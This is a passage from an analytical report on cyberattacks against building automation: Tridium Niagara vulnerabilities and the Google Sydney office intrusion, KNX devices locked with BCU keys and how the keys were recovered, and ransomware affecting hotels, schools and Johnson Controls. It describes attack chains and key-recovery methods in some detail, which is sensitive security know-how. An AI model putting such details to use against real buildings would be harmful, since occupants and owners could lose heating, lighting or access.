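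SecurityWeek's *Niagara Vulnerabilities Put Office Buildings, Airports, Hospitals at Risk* reported that a Tridium spokesperson had promised an update within 30 days. The company roughly met that deadline. ICS-CERT published a fuller advisory on August 15. A later revision, *Tridium Niagara Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2012), describes four flaws and a patch that Rios and McCorkle had confirmed was effective.

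Early in 2013, at a conference in Puerto Rico, the two researchers took control of a Niagara system through new flaws, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Tridium released another patch that February, and ICS-CERT published an advisory about a fifth flaw. The table gives ICS-CERT's severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Made public | Class of flaw | What an intruder gained | Severity |
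|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Directory traversal | Files outside the folders meant for web visitors, including the one containing all usernames and passwords | 5.0 |
| July 2012 | Weak credential storage | Passwords in a form that an intruder could turn back into readable text | 7.8 |
| August 2012 | Credentials in a cookie | A username and password, thinly disguised, in data that the user's browser stores | 7.1 |
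| August 2012 | Predictable session numbers | A way to guess the number that identifies a user who has logged in | 7.1 |
| February 2013 | Second directory traversal | Control of the system, starting from any valid account or an enabled guest account | 8.5 |

Reading the scores row by row is misleading because the flaws can be combined. The July directory traversal has the lowest score because on its own it only discloses a file, but that file held the passwords, and the credential flaw made them readable. An attacker who used both flaws could log in as the administrator, and the login would look genuine.

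Sources differ on whether an intruder needed a login. Peterson wrote that one was needed but any account would do. ICS-CERT scored the July flaw as needing none, and Rios said the same in a 2014 talk. In practice the difference was often small. According to Peterson, the Niagara installation automatically created a guest account and a demonstration account, and an owner who had not disabled them in effect let anyone log in. He complained that ICS-CERT's July alert buried the essential step of disabling these accounts among general advice about firewalls and assessment software.

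The researchers and the company also disagreed about who was at fault. Honeywell responded to the alert by offering customers guidance on checking their systems' configuration. Rios accused Tridium of blaming customers for poor design. ICS-CERT's advisory supports Rios on this point, since it records that Niagara did not block access to the restricted folders by default. The customers had left the default settings unchanged.

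Rios, McCorkle and Peterson thought that ICS-CERT should have warned owners sooner. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the agency, said it had delayed to give Tridium time to work on fixes. Agencies often wait because attackers can also learn from an early warning where to look. That reason is less persuasive here because attackers had already been inside at least two buildings by March, and owners could have kept them out without a patch by disconnecting their systems from the internet, as the staff of the state building had shown in January. An earlier warning would not have prevented either of those intrusions, but it could have protected owners whose addresses appeared in the next list.

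### Google's office at Wharf 7

By May 2013 Rios and McCorkle were working for the security company Cylance on a project to find industrial control systems open to the internet. They used Shodan to compile a spreadsheet of Niagara systems, and one entry had Google in its name. They opened the address and found a login page for "GoogleWharf7", which they identified through a web search as Google's office in the Pyrmont district of Sydney.

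The device was running a slightly outdated version of Niagara without the available patch. The researchers used their own software to download its configuration file, which contained usernames and encoded passwords for the Google employees who managed the system. They decoded the administrator's password with a tool they had written and logged in.

The researchers downloaded the file through a directory traversal flaw, but accounts differ on which one. iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* points to the flaws that Tridium patched in 2012. Two other accounts suggest the flaw that Tridium patched in February 2013. Threatpost reported that Cylance had known of the vulnerability for six months, and Zetter linked it to an attack that the researchers had demonstrated in January 2013. Either way, a patch had been available for months.

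Behind the login, the researchers found floor and roof plans and a diagram of the third floor's water pipes, which showed water temperatures and a leak in one of the kitchens. Buttons led to schedules, active alarms and manual overrides. One button had a picture of a hammer and the label "AfterHours". In BlackBerry's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013), the post announcing Cylance's findings, the researchers said they did not know what one of the buttons did and had been afraid to test it.

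They pressed none of the buttons. Rios told Zetter that the device was fragile and that they did not want to take it down. They believed they could have replaced files on the device or taken over its operating system, but they did neither. They reported the problem through Google's program for rewarding people who find security flaws. Google took the system offline but paid no reward because the report did not qualify.

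Google had not asked for the test. The researchers decoded employees' passwords and logged in with one before they told anyone. They guessed correctly that Google would welcome the report, and no account describes any harm to the building, but an owner who found the same activity in a log could not have told it apart from an attacker's reconnaissance.

A Google spokesman confirmed the intrusion to Wired but disputed how much it had exposed. He said the system could control only heating and air conditioning, not electricity, elevators or doors, and was on a dedicated line with no connection to the corporate network or any other automation system. He based part of this account on a report by Google's staff in Australia, which the company did not show to Wired.

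### How much the researchers proved

Cylance published pictures of the screens and Google confirmed the intrusion, so nobody disputes that the researchers obtained the password file, decoded the administrator's password and saw the control panels.

It is reasonable to infer that they could have changed the temperature. In Dark Reading's *Google Building Management System Hack Highlights SCADA Security Challenges*, Rios said, "We do know we could have controlled the HVAC systems", but declined to speculate about other effects. Google agreed that the system controlled heating and cooling, and the intruder in the state building in 2012 had used a Niagara interface to control them there. The effect in the Sydney office is unknown because nobody tested the buttons and Google did not describe any local limits or safeguards on the equipment.

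The claim that the Cylance researchers could have taken over the device's operating system has weaker support. They had demonstrated this on Niagara in January 2013 but did not try it in Sydney, so the iTnews headline is wrong to credit them with root access (complete control of the operating system). iTnews also reported that they had obtained the root password, but the researchers wrote in Cylance's post that it was the device administrator's password and that they had not gone on to take root access.

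McCorkle told Zetter that an attacker could then have reached any other control system on the same network. Google replied that there were none. No outsider has checked this, and Google had an interest in minimizing the incident. But its reply was specific, and Zetter also noted that the system ran on a DSL line (broadband over a telephone wire), which fits Google's description of a line separate from the corporate network.

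Threatpost raised the possibility of turning off alarms and perhaps unlocking doors, but added that this would depend on how the owner had configured the device. The panels did have alarm buttons, but an alarm in a building management system is often just a notice that a temperature or a pump is out of range, so the buttons do not show that the device controlled burglar or fire alarms. Later accounts presented these possibilities as fact. *Smarter Structures, Safer Spaces*, an ASIS International article for security managers, describes the researchers as having accessed the network that controls lighting, fire and life-safety systems, and more. Google had told ZDNet, whose report Briskinfosec (2013) copied, that the device managed only the air conditioning.

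Google's dedicated line kept the air conditioning off the corporate network, so an intruder could not easily use it to reach Google's data. But the line connected the controller directly to the internet, and the controller had no effective defense once its login page failed. The staff who monitored Google's main network probably could not see the controller either, which may be why nobody had patched it.

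The case also provides little evidence about data centers, because Wharf 7 was an office. A cooling failure there would have made staff uncomfortably warm and perhaps closed a floor. The researchers published nothing about the controls that cool Google's servers, which may use quite different equipment and rules.

### The integrator's part

Google appears to have used an outside integrator to set up the system, according to Zetter. No account names the company or includes its response. Rios and McCorkle called the case typical of what happens when integrators connect a customer's controls to the internet for remote maintenance and then fail to install patches. "The end user doesn't realize these things are in their networks", Rios said.

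The researchers had made the same argument to Reuters a few months earlier, when they reported that about 21,000 Niagara systems were open to the internet. They said many owners did not know this because a contractor had installed the system. Staff usually operated the controls from inside the building, so the internet connection was an unused backup. The researchers also criticized Tridium for configuring Niagara to connect to the internet by default, although the software worked without it.

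Patches also spread slowly because Tridium sold Niagara through resellers, integrators and energy service companies, so its warnings could easily fail to get past a company that no longer had a contract with the building. McCorkle told Zetter that a large vendor of control systems had once said that fewer than one in a thousand customers downloaded its patches. The remark is secondhand and the vendor is unnamed, so it can't support a precise rate, but the Sydney case is consistent with it.

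In May 2013 the researchers counted more than 25,000 Niagara systems on the internet, which would be 7% to 10% of all installations by Tridium's figures at the time. Cylance wrote in its post that the "exact issue" in Sydney affected tens of thousands of devices. McCorkle more cautiously told Zetter that a good percentage of them were likely unpatched. McCorkle's claim is better supported, because the researchers had counted systems they could reach, and no account reports that they tested each one for the flaw.

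### Niagara's flaws in 2025

Researchers have continued to find flaws in Niagara. One that CISA published in 2018 let an attacker log in to the local platform as an administrator through a disabled account. CISA's *Tridium Niagara* (2019) describes two more that let someone with access to the machine gain greater privileges.

The most thorough recent examination of Niagara is by Nozomi Networks, and The Hacker News (2025) covered it in July. Nozomi's researchers found 13 vulnerabilities in version 4.13, which Tridium confirmed. The public catalog of software flaws lists them as ten because some are closely related. The highest severity score among the ten is 7.7 out of 10, which is below the 9.0 that the usual scale requires for "critical", the word Nozomi uses in its title. According to the published scores, an attacker needs an account on the system to exploit eight of the ten. The two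 that need no account score 5.3 each.

Nozomi was concerned that an attacker could combine two of the flaws. Niagara can send its activity logs to another computer on the network. If the logs travel without encryption, an eavesdropper can pick out a secret token that is meant to prove that a request comes from the administrator's own browser. The attacker must then trick the administrator into opening a prepared link, which makes Niagara record far more detail in its logs, including the code that identifies the administrator's session. With that code the attacker can act as the administrator, create a new account for later use and steal the key that protects the device's encrypted connections. The attacker can then take over the platform as well as the station, and finally the whole machine.

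For this attack to work, the attacker must already be on the building's network and able to intercept traffic to and from the Niagara device. Someone must also have turned on log forwarding without encryption, a setting that triggers a warning on Niagara's security dashboard, and the administrator must open the link. By contrast, an outsider in 2012 needed only an internet connection and a building with the old default settings.

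These conditions offer less protection in a building with a poorly segmented network. An intruder who has taken over a contractor's laptop or a camera on the same network may be able to meet the location condition, and a careful owner might well turn on log forwarding to record who changed what. Nozomi advised owners to segment their networks and monitor traffic, and recommended its own product for the monitoring.

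Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers, reported that hackers could use the flaws to manipulate physical systems or disable security alarms. An attacker who controlled a station running such equipment would be able to do this, but Nozomi's account describes taking over a Niagara device and includes no test on a working building. CISA's assessment of one of the ten flaws, reproduced in GCVE (2025), records no known exploitation.

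Tridium handled these reports very differently from those of 2012. The catalog entry for that flaw dates from May 8, 2025, about two months before Nozomi published the details of the attack, and directs owners to corrected versions of the software. Building Controls Group's *Update Your Niagara Software to Address Several Vulnerabilities* (2025), a reseller's copy of Tridium's bulletin, lists the changes, which include stricter checks on who may write to files and stronger cryptographic settings. The bulletin covers supported releases in the 4.10, 4.14 and 4.15 series. Owners with older releases have to upgrade first, which in many buildings means calling the integrator.

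## KNX devices locked with their own security key, 2021 to 2026

In the attacks on KNX buildings that came to light in 2021, the owners had set no password on their light switches and heating controls, so the attackers set one and locked them out. The Niagara intruders of 2012 and 2013, by contrast, got past existing passwords.

### How an installer programs a KNX building

KNX has no central controller. Each wall switch, motion detector and relay runs its own program, and a pair of wires called the bus connects them. A device sends a short message, called a telegram, whenever something happens, as *Forensic analysis of home automation systems* describes. When somebody presses a switch, the telegram contains a group address, a number the installer assigned to a function such as the lights in one meeting room. Every device stores a table of the group addresses that concern it. The relay for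 those lights finds the number in its table and turns them on, while a window blind on the same wires finds no match and ignores the telegram.

The installer writes these tables on a laptop with a program called ETS and loads them into the devices one by one. The laptop can connect directly to the bus, or reach it over an ordinary computer network through a gateway. Eberstaller's *House of Br1cks*, slides from a talk by a Limes Security researcher, describes KNX over such networks as insecure by default. Anyone who reaches an unprotected gateway can send the same programming commands as the installer.

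With this design, no single server failure can darken the whole building. But if the devices lose their programs, somebody has to reload each one.

### The BCU key

The BCU (bus coupling unit) key is an optional 4-byte password that protects a device's program. Installers write it as eight characters. Without the key, nobody can change the device's settings or program, and on many models nobody can reset the device either. Ordinary telegrams still work, so staff can keep using the lights.

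When an installer sets a key in ETS, the software puts the same key into every device in the project that supports one, according to equipment maker ABB's bulletin *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022). ETS then supplies the key automatically whenever the installer opens the original project file, so the installer hardly notices it.

The KNX Association, the Brussels organization behind the standard, said on its support page that nobody could reset a forgotten key from outside, because this would make the protection meaningless. It advised installers to use the key option with care and to send locked devices back to the manufacturer. The advice is sensible for avoiding lockouts from forgotten keys, but an installer who responded by leaving the key unset also left the device open to attack.

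A KNX device with no key accepts the first one it receives, from anybody. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) describes how an attacker who can reach the installation can erase the devices' programs and then set a key. The installer could normally reload the programs from the project file, but can't do so without the attacker's key.

### An office building in Germany, October 2021

In the autumn of 2021, a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of devices in a KNX system it had built for a client's office building. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reported that attackers had wiped and locked three-quarters of the devices, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. For weeks, staff had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

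According to Eberstaller's slides, the building also lost its heating and ventilation. A dentist in the building could not work because the compressed air that powers the drills had stopped too. All the vendors the firm contacted considered the devices dead and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000. The KNX Association wrote on its support page that manufacturers knew how to reset a forgotten key, but Peter Panholzer of Limes Security told Dark Reading that most of them cannot.

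The firm called Limes Security in October. Limes co-founder Thomas Brandstetter had warned in the 2017 Black Hat paper that intruders could reprogram KNX motion detectors.

Dark Reading reports as fact that the attackers got in through an unsecured network port left open to the internet. Eberstaller's slides present this as a theory, in which the attackers connected to the building's KNX gateway over the internet, listed the devices on the bus, erased their programs and set the key. The theory is probably right, since it fits the state of the devices, but the building had no logs or network traffic recordings that could confirm it, and KNX devices do not normally record who programmed them.

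Unlike the extortionists who have locked other buildings' systems, the attackers left no ransom note. Limes had no log either, and could not say who the attackers were or what they wanted. Panholzer suspected one group or a few, and the researchers thought the attackers knew KNX well. Limes set up a decoy building system to attract them, but nobody had attacked it by December 2021.

### Recovering the key

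A 4-byte key has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.29 billion. A fast computer could try them all almost instantly if it could test them by itself. But only the locked device could check a guess, and each guess had to travel over the bus, which carries just 9,600 bits per second.

Published estimates differ on how long it would take to try all 4.29 billion possible keys. Dark Reading reported more than a year, which implies that the devices answered fewer than about 136 guesses a second. Panholzer estimated four years in Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022), which implies about 34 a second. Eberstaller's slides put the speed at about 10 a second, at which a full search would take more than 13 years. On average, a search would find the key in half the time, but that is still too long for a building to go without lights.

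| Search | Guesses per second | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading's account | fewer than 136 | over 1 year |
| Panholzer in Ampere News | 34 | 4 years |
| Eberstaller's slides | 10 | 13.6 years |
| Many devices in parallel (see below) | about 1,100 | 45 days |

The researchers therefore looked for the key inside a device. The engineering firm sent them four locked devices from different manufacturers. Some had chips that can block outsiders from copying their memory, but the manufacturer of one device had not turned this protection on. The team copied that device's memory, narrowed down where the key was likely to be, and tried only the values stored there. After about a week of preparation, they found the key in 45 minutes, stored in readable form.

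The key then opened all four devices, because the attackers had used the same one throughout the building. One badly protected product was therefore enough to recover them all. The firm still had the project file, so it could enter the key in its software and reload the programs, and the system was working again within 30 minutes. Panholzer said that recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different key, and that the owner would probably have had to buy new devices. The attackers had used a single key in every case Limes had handled by then, which suggests that they did not care about making recovery impossible, or had not thought about it.

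The shared key also made it possible to unlock devices at a site where the Limes method failed. In February 2022 somebody who signed as John described the case in a German forum thread titled *Objekt mit 12 Linien & >300 Geräten angegriffen; 70% der Geräte kaputtprogrammiert* (roughly, "Site with 12 lines and over 300 devices attacked; 70% of the devices wrecked"). Attackers had locked this second site in late December. All the devices John had were from one manufacturer, which had protected their memory. John assumed that they had the same key and tried a different part of the range of possible keys on each of nearly 70 devices. John had expected this to take up to 45 days, but one device accepted a guess after about 15. The method is useless for a small house with a dozen devices, or against attackers who vary the key.

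A cheap logger on the bus could have made all this unnecessary. The BCU key is sent over the bus as readable text when somebody sets it, so a logger would have recorded the attackers' key along with the commands that wiped the devices. Eberstaller's slides recommend installing one.

### How many buildings?

A second victim, also a European firm, contacted Limes in December 2021. It believed the attackers had come in through a gateway installed for the construction phase. The installers should have removed the gateway when they handed over the building, but they forgot, and it stayed connected.

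Nearly all the detailed accounts of these attacks come from Limes, which sells security services for industrial control systems and has not named the victims. Others have described the same pattern. In *Security*, an article on the KNX Association's website, the British integrator Andy Ellis describes a call from a site more than ten years old that had lost its lighting and heating. Ellis first suspected the power supply, but the switches' indicator lights were on. Their tables of group addresses were empty, and they refused new programs because somebody had set a BCU key. As far as anybody at the site knew, no installer had set one. Most of the devices could not be reset, and replacing them would cost many thousands of pounds. Ellis never proved the cause but thought a remote attack very probable, because the system was connected to the outside.

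Schneider Electric's *Cyber Attacks against KNX Systems Improperly Exposed to the Internet* (November 9, 2021) cites confirmed reports of attackers changing setpoints and device passwords. ABB, another large manufacturer, issued a warning in January 2022 and said the attack it heard about most often was the unauthorized setting of a BCU key.

According to Ampere News, the researchers knew of at least 20 affected buildings by November 2022. Panholzer said the attacks had slowed but not stopped, and that the attackers were still not asking for money. The count of 20 is one company's minimum, and the separate accounts cannot be added to it because they may describe the same buildings. For example, the forum thread's title describes a site that lost 70% of its more than 300 devices, which could easily be the German office building.

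After that, there is little public evidence of new cases. SecurityWeek's *Building Automation System Exploit Brings KNX Security Back in Spotlight* reported in 2023 that somebody had published attack code for some of Schneider Electric's KNX products. The code exploited two older flaws that the company had already patched, and it did not involve the BCU key. SecurityWeek found no new reports of attackers exploiting KNX flaws.

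### CVE-2023-4346

In August 2023, almost two years after the German case, the lockout problem was listed in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2023-4346. CISA credited Eberstaller with reporting it. The agency's advisory covers all versions of KNX devices that use a particular form of authorization and have no BCU key set. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. An attacker needs no account and no help from a user but obtains no secrets, so the score counts only the loss of the device's function.

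CISA added that the outcome depends on how the manufacturer built the device, which may be why a quarter of the devices in the German office survived. It also noted that someone with physical access to a device could lock it in the same way without using the internet.

Within days of the advisory, Küppers, Schuba and colleagues at the Aachen University of Applied Sciences in Germany presented *Security analysis of the KNX smart building protocol* (2023), a study of new devices from Merten, Gira and Siemens. They checked whether known weaknesses, such as unencrypted communication and badly stored passwords, still occurred in current products. They also discovered a previously unknown, high-risk flaw involving BCU keys. This flaw mattered more than it would have in 2021, because setting a BCU key had since become the standard advice against lockouts.

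On July 15, 2026, CISA (2026) added CVE-2023-4346 to its list of flaws known to be exploited, citing "evidence of active exploitation". US federal civilian agencies must act on the list, and Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reported a deadline of July 29. The requirement probably affected few agencies, since KNX is rare in the United States. They had no patch to install and could only change how they set up and connected their devices.

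Inside Lighting took the listing as confirmation that the attacks had never stopped, but CISA's notice gives no date, place or number of victims. CISA's 2023 advisory already mentioned reports of active exploitation, so the evidence behind the listing could be old. OpenCVE (2023), a vulnerability-tracking site, showed exploitation of the flaw as "none" until the day of the listing, when it changed to "active". Its record also includes a statistical forecast that puts the chance of exploitation in the near future below 1%. New lockouts may well have occurred in 2026, but nobody has publicly described one the way Limes described the German case.

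The number of possible targets is better documented. Limes reports that scans by another company, Alpha Strike Labs, still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems on the internet, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Keuper (2019), in *Vulnerability in KNX Standard for Residential and Commercial Building Automation*, counted 17,444 exposed buildings worldwide more than two years before the lockouts became known. The two scans probably did not measure the same thing, because Keuper found almost as many buildings in Spain as in Germany, and Spain is not among the countries where Alpha Strike Labs found most of its systems. The difference of less than a tenth between the totals is therefore probably not a reliable measure of how much exposure fell over seven years of warnings. Both scans also counted systems that outsiders can reach, including some whose owners will have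 set a BCU key, which prevents an attacker from locking the devices this way.

### The standard or the installers?

Inside Lighting blames the KNX standard rather than any manufacturer's code. It argues that every product using this form of authorization will have the flaw until the KNX Association changes the protocol, and that the Association has only given owners a checklist for avoiding such attacks.

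The KNX Association blames the way people install its systems. Its chief technology and financial officer, Joost Demarest, told Dark Reading that the organization had "repeatedly warned" against opening KNX systems to the internet and that "these habits seems to still exist in the field". The KNX Association (2021) said in a November 9 statement that owners could easily avoid such attacks by never making an installation reachable from the internet without a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only authorized users can join. ABB denied that these were direct attacks on KNX.

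Limes partly agrees with the Association. Panholzer praised its documentation, and the researchers told Ampere News that the devices were not the problem. But Eberstaller's slides describe the BCU key as "hardly documented".

The Association's reply explains how the attackers got in, but not why a building then went weeks without working light switches. That followed from two design choices. A device accepts its first key from anyone, and the owner often cannot remove that key, even with the device in hand. According to Eberstaller's slides, most comparable devices outside KNX have some kind of factory reset. The Association's objection to a reset is reasonable for a switch in a public corridor, where a visitor could tamper with it, but much weaker for a relay in a locked electrical cabinet. A reset that also erased the program would have let the German firm reload its project file on the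 first day.

Many owners probably never saw the guidance. Eberstaller notes in the slides that electricians set up these systems, and that network security is a different trade. DIVD's *KNXNet/IP gateways often left open to the internet* (2022), a case file from a Dutch group of volunteers who look for exposed systems and warn their owners, describes how the gateways become exposed. An installer opens a port to set up the system and should close it afterwards, but often does not. The lights work, so the owner has no reason to ask about the port. DIVD scanned for such gateways from December 2022 and began notifying the people responsible in May 2023.

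Since then, the Association has recommended setting a BCU key in every project, including finished ones, and giving it to the building's owner. Julio Díaz García, a Spanish KNX trainer, gives the same advice in the article that includes Ellis's account. Even this short key is a good defense against an attacker guessing 10 keys a second over the bus. But setting a key brings back the older danger of losing it. ABB warns that devices become unusable if their key is lost and must be replaced. If an integrator keeps the only copy and then goes out of business, the owner may have to pay for new devices even without an attack.

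### What KNX Secure adds

The BCU key does not protect the ordinary telegrams that switch lights and change room temperatures. Anyone who can reach the bus can still send them, just as anyone can write to a basic BACnet device. KNX Association's *KNX Secure Position Paper* distinguishes the project password, which protects the devices' configuration, from KNX Secure, which protects the messages they exchange in daily use.

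KNX Secure has two parts. KNX IP Secure encrypts the traffic that crosses an ordinary computer network, so a stranger who finds the gateway cannot use it without credentials. KNX Data Secure works between the devices themselves, on any medium, and authenticates or encrypts selected messages, so a relay can reject a command from a device clipped onto the wires in a ceiling. Both use AES-128, a widely trusted form of encryption. According to KNX Association's *What makes KNX the secure solution for your smart building?*, more than 1,000 devices are now certified, and VDE, a German testing organization, certified the technology in 2022.

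In the German case, a secure gateway would probably have stopped the attackers before they reached the bus, which is why ABB recommends one. Data Secure would have mattered more if the attackers had entered through a socket or a cable inside the building.

The KNX Association says installers should evaluate case by case where KNX Secure adds value, so a new building can have it on the gateway, on a few sensitive devices or nowhere. Installers must also keep the strong passwords that ETS suggests. The Association still requires a VPN for any connection over the internet. It recommends separating the KNX network from other networks and giving special attention to wireless devices and to public areas, where a visitor could reach the wires unobserved.

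Some weaknesses lie outside the installer's control. Gützkow's 2022 master's thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin, *Security Analysis of the KNXnet/IP Secure Protocol*, found conceptual flaws in the protocol and showed that version 5 of ETS stored secrets insecurely. An intruder who takes over the integrator's laptop may therefore find the secrets needed to access a building's KNX system, even if the building uses KNX Secure correctly.

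KNX Secure products were not widely available until around 2020 and 2021, so sites like the one Ellis visited, already more than ten years old, generally have none. An owner can protect the route in from the internet by replacing a single gateway, but protecting the messages on the bus would require replacing the devices inside the walls, the same work that the German firm's vendors had priced at more than $100,000.

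## Ransom demands against buildings

The attackers who locked the KNX buildings never asked for money, but others have. News reports tend to use the word "ransomware" for three different situations. In the first, criminals take over a building's controls and threaten to shut the building down. In the second, they encrypt the computers that staff use to run the building and demand money for the key, which is ransomware in the usual sense. In the third, they do this to a company that makes building controls, and its customers' buildings may keep running normally. The first is the most alarming and has the least evidence behind it.

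### The clinic and "siegeware"

In February 2019 Stephen Cobb, a researcher at the security software company ESET, described a ransom demand on the company's blog, WeLiveSecurity. He asked readers to imagine managing a dozen buildings and receiving a text message. The senders had hacked the control systems at one address, an upscale medical clinic, and would close it for three days unless they received $50,000 in Bitcoin within 24 hours.

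Cobb then wrote that he had met an operations manager who really had received such a message. Her company refused to pay, and the attackers disrupted the tenants' use of the building. The company already had a crisis plan, and its response team quickly put backup measures in place, although extortion through the building's controls was new to them.

Cobb is the only source for this account. He did not name the victim or describe the backup measures, the equipment that failed or the length of the disruption. He wrote only that the manager got a message "like that", so it is unclear whether the clinic, the sum and the deadline come from the real case. The police told the manager they had seen such attacks before, but Cobb identified no other victim. ESET sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in the warning.

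Still, the technical part of the story is easy to believe. In 2012 an intruder had changed the temperatures in a US state government building through a web page, without asking for anything. The claim that somebody has used the same kind of access to demand money depends on Cobb's word.

Cobb called this "siegeware", meaning the use of software to make a credible extortion demand by impairing how a building works. To show how many buildings were at risk, he searched Shodan for one category of internet-exposed system and found 35,000, up from about 21,000 less than six months earlier. Changes in Shodan's coverage may explain much of the rise. One of the systems was a live screen for the data center cooling at a large American university, which anyone could open without a password.

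### The Austrian hotel

In January 2017 the news site The Local reported that criminals had taken over the electronic keys of the Romantik Seehotel Jägerwirt, a four-star hotel in the Austrian Alps, and locked hundreds of guests in or out of their rooms until the hotel paid. The blog DataBreaches.net repeated the story in *Austrian hotel pays ransomware demand to unlock guests’ rooms* (2017), then added a correction. News organizations around the world also ran the story, and The Local's *Bitcoin hotel hack victim speaks out* lists 15 of them.

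The hotel's spokeswoman said the attack trapped nobody, according to PCMag's *Fully booked hotel pays hacker ransom to regain control*. Christoph Brandstätter, the managing director, explained that fire codes require hotel locks to open from the inside even when the system fails (Morris, 2017, *Hackers Hijack Hotel’s Smart Locks, Demand Ransom*).

The hotel lost its reservation system and, for 24 hours, could not make key cards for new arrivals. Brandstätter told Motherboard that the 180 guests who had already checked in could come and go, because the owners could open the doors with an internal system that had no connection to the infected computers.

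Whether anyone was locked out is less clear. The New York Times, in *Hackers Use New Tactic at Austrian Hotel*, reported that about a dozen guests could not get into their rooms and that receptionists tried in vain to make new cards. Both accounts could be true if those guests had just arrived or had cards that needed renewing. A reader commenting under Schneier (2017), *IoT Ransomware against Austrian Hotel*, who described designing hotel locks before wireless networks were available, wrote that such a lock had its own clock and read the room and expiry date from the card. If the Jägerwirt's locks worked similarly, valid cards would have kept working without the hotel's computers.

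In the email, the attackers demanded two bitcoins, then worth $1,600 to $1,800, and threatened to double the price at the end of the day. The hotel paid and got its systems back. According to The Register's *Ransomware avalanche at Alpine hotel puts room keycards on ice*, the attackers left a way back in, but their next attempt failed because the hotel had replaced its computers and separated some of its networks. Brandstätter also planned to return to mechanical keys.

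The attackers encrypted office computers, one of which happened to make the door keys. As far as any account shows, they never operated the locks or interfered with the heating.

### Schools and a hospital

A story circulates in the building trade that ransomware shut down a US school district's heating and cooling. According to *Hackers Don’t Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026), an article on the trade site AutomatedBuildings.com, the buildings stayed closed until the district met the attackers' demands. The article doesn't name the district or give a date or source.

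Officials in at least three districts have named heating or cooling among the systems an attack affected, but no published account describes attackers turning the equipment off. No district is known to have paid a ransom.

The closest match is Richmond Community Schools in Michigan, where IT staff found ransomware on December 27, 2019, during routine updates. The district's statement, reproduced in ClickOnDetroit's *Richmond schools close due to ransomware virus found over winter break* (2020), lists heating among the "critical operating systems" affected, along with telephones, copiers and classroom technology. The district closed its schools on January 2 and 3 for what it called "a building problem", which suggests the heating influenced the decision. The attackers demanded $10,000 in bitcoin, and the superintendent, Brian Walmsley, refused to pay, according to CBS News' *Ransomware attack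 shuts down some Michigan schools*.

Walmsley also said that the malware had come in through a network connection with the district's heating and cooling contractor. EdScoop's headline, *Ransomware used HVAC to infect Michigan K-12 district*, is misleading, since nothing in the article suggests that the attackers used a boiler or thermostat. Staff shut down all systems when they found the malware, so the heating controls may have been unavailable because of the ransomware itself or because staff had switched off the computers that ran them.

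In September 2025 a ransomware attack on its servers forced the school district in Uvalde, Texas, to close its schools. The Record's *Uvalde school district says ransomware attack forcing closure until Thursday* quoted a district spokeswoman, who said that the attack had severely affected "access to essential systems", including phones, air-conditioning controls, cameras and visitor management. Losing access to the controls is a loss of view, and perhaps a lockout, but the air conditioning may have kept running. About a week later, KSAT's *Uvalde CISD restores phone lines in time for return to school Monday* (2025) reported that the district said it had restored its heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. Cameras and visitor checks probably mattered at least as much to the closure, since a gunman had killed 19 students and two teachers at one of the district's schools in 2022.

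The newest case is in Jerome, Idaho, where a district of about 4,000 students discovered an attack on October 17, 2026, and closed its schools for two days. According to Idaho News 6's *Jerome schools closed Monday after weekend cyber attack targets district networks*, the hackers gained control of some internet-connected systems, and the superintendent, Brent Johnson, described cameras, door locks, heating and air conditioning as core systems for keeping students safe. Cybernews' *Hackers take control of school cameras, locks, and HVAC* states more definitely that the hackers controlled those systems. Neither article mentions the attackers opening a door or changing a temperature, so "control" may mean only that staff lost access. The district has not disclosed the size of the demand or whether it paid.

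A school closure after a ransomware attack is weak evidence that the heating failed. Days after the Jerome attack, ransomware closed the schools in Oneonta, New York, for two days, but Cybernews' *Ransomware chaos hits Richmond, Oneonta school districts as cyberattacks pile up* mentions no effect on building controls there. Around the same time, schools in Richmond, Virginia, lost Wi-Fi, phones and cameras, but all 53 campuses stayed open and taught lessons on paper.

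The evidence from hospitals is weaker still. Kroll cites a 2021 case in which attackers who had hacked the heating and cooling contractor for Boston Children's Hospital claimed to have access to the hospital's system too. They tried to extort money from the contractor, which did not pay. Kroll reports no loss of cooling. No documented case of ransomware shutting down a hospital's heating or cooling seems to be public, although hospitals often suffer ransomware attacks and may have little reason to publish details about their ventilation.

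### Johnson Controls, 2023

Johnson Controls, one of the largest makers of building equipment, sells Metasys, a BMS, and OpenBlue, a software platform for managing buildings. On the weekend of September 23, 2023, attackers deployed ransomware on part of the company's internal IT network and stole data. *Johnson Controls falls victim to ransomware attack*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, traces the attack to systems in the company's Asian offices. Several subsidiaries, including the air-conditioning maker York and the fire-alarm maker Simplex, showed outage messages on their login pages and customer portals.

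Cybersecurity Dive reported that a threat researcher had published a ransom note from a group called Dark Angels, and The Record cited a report that the group wanted $51 million. Johnson Controls estimated in its *FY2024 First Quarter Form 10-Q* that the attack had reduced its net income by about $27 million between October and December 2023, after insurance payments. Cybersecurity Dive broke this down into $23 million for the response and $4 million in lost and deferred revenue. BizTimes' *Three-week cyber attack incident had $60 million impact on Johnson Controls’ sales* gives a larger figure because it measures sales instead of income, so the two should not be added. For comparison, the company's sales that quarter were $6.1 billion.

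Johnson Controls told investors that it had seen no evidence of impact on its digital products, including OpenBlue and Metasys. The company had an interest in reassuring customers, but no published account names a building that lost heating, cooling or alarms. Kroll wrote that the impact appeared limited to Johnson Controls and, in the same sentence, that the attack had widespread consequences for customers, but it gave no examples.

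Customers had more reason to worry about the stolen data. Alvarez and Lyngaas (2023), in *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed*, quoted an internal US Department of Homeland Security memo saying that Johnson Controls held sensitive contracts that "depict the physical security of many DHS facilities". The department said nobody had breached its own networks.

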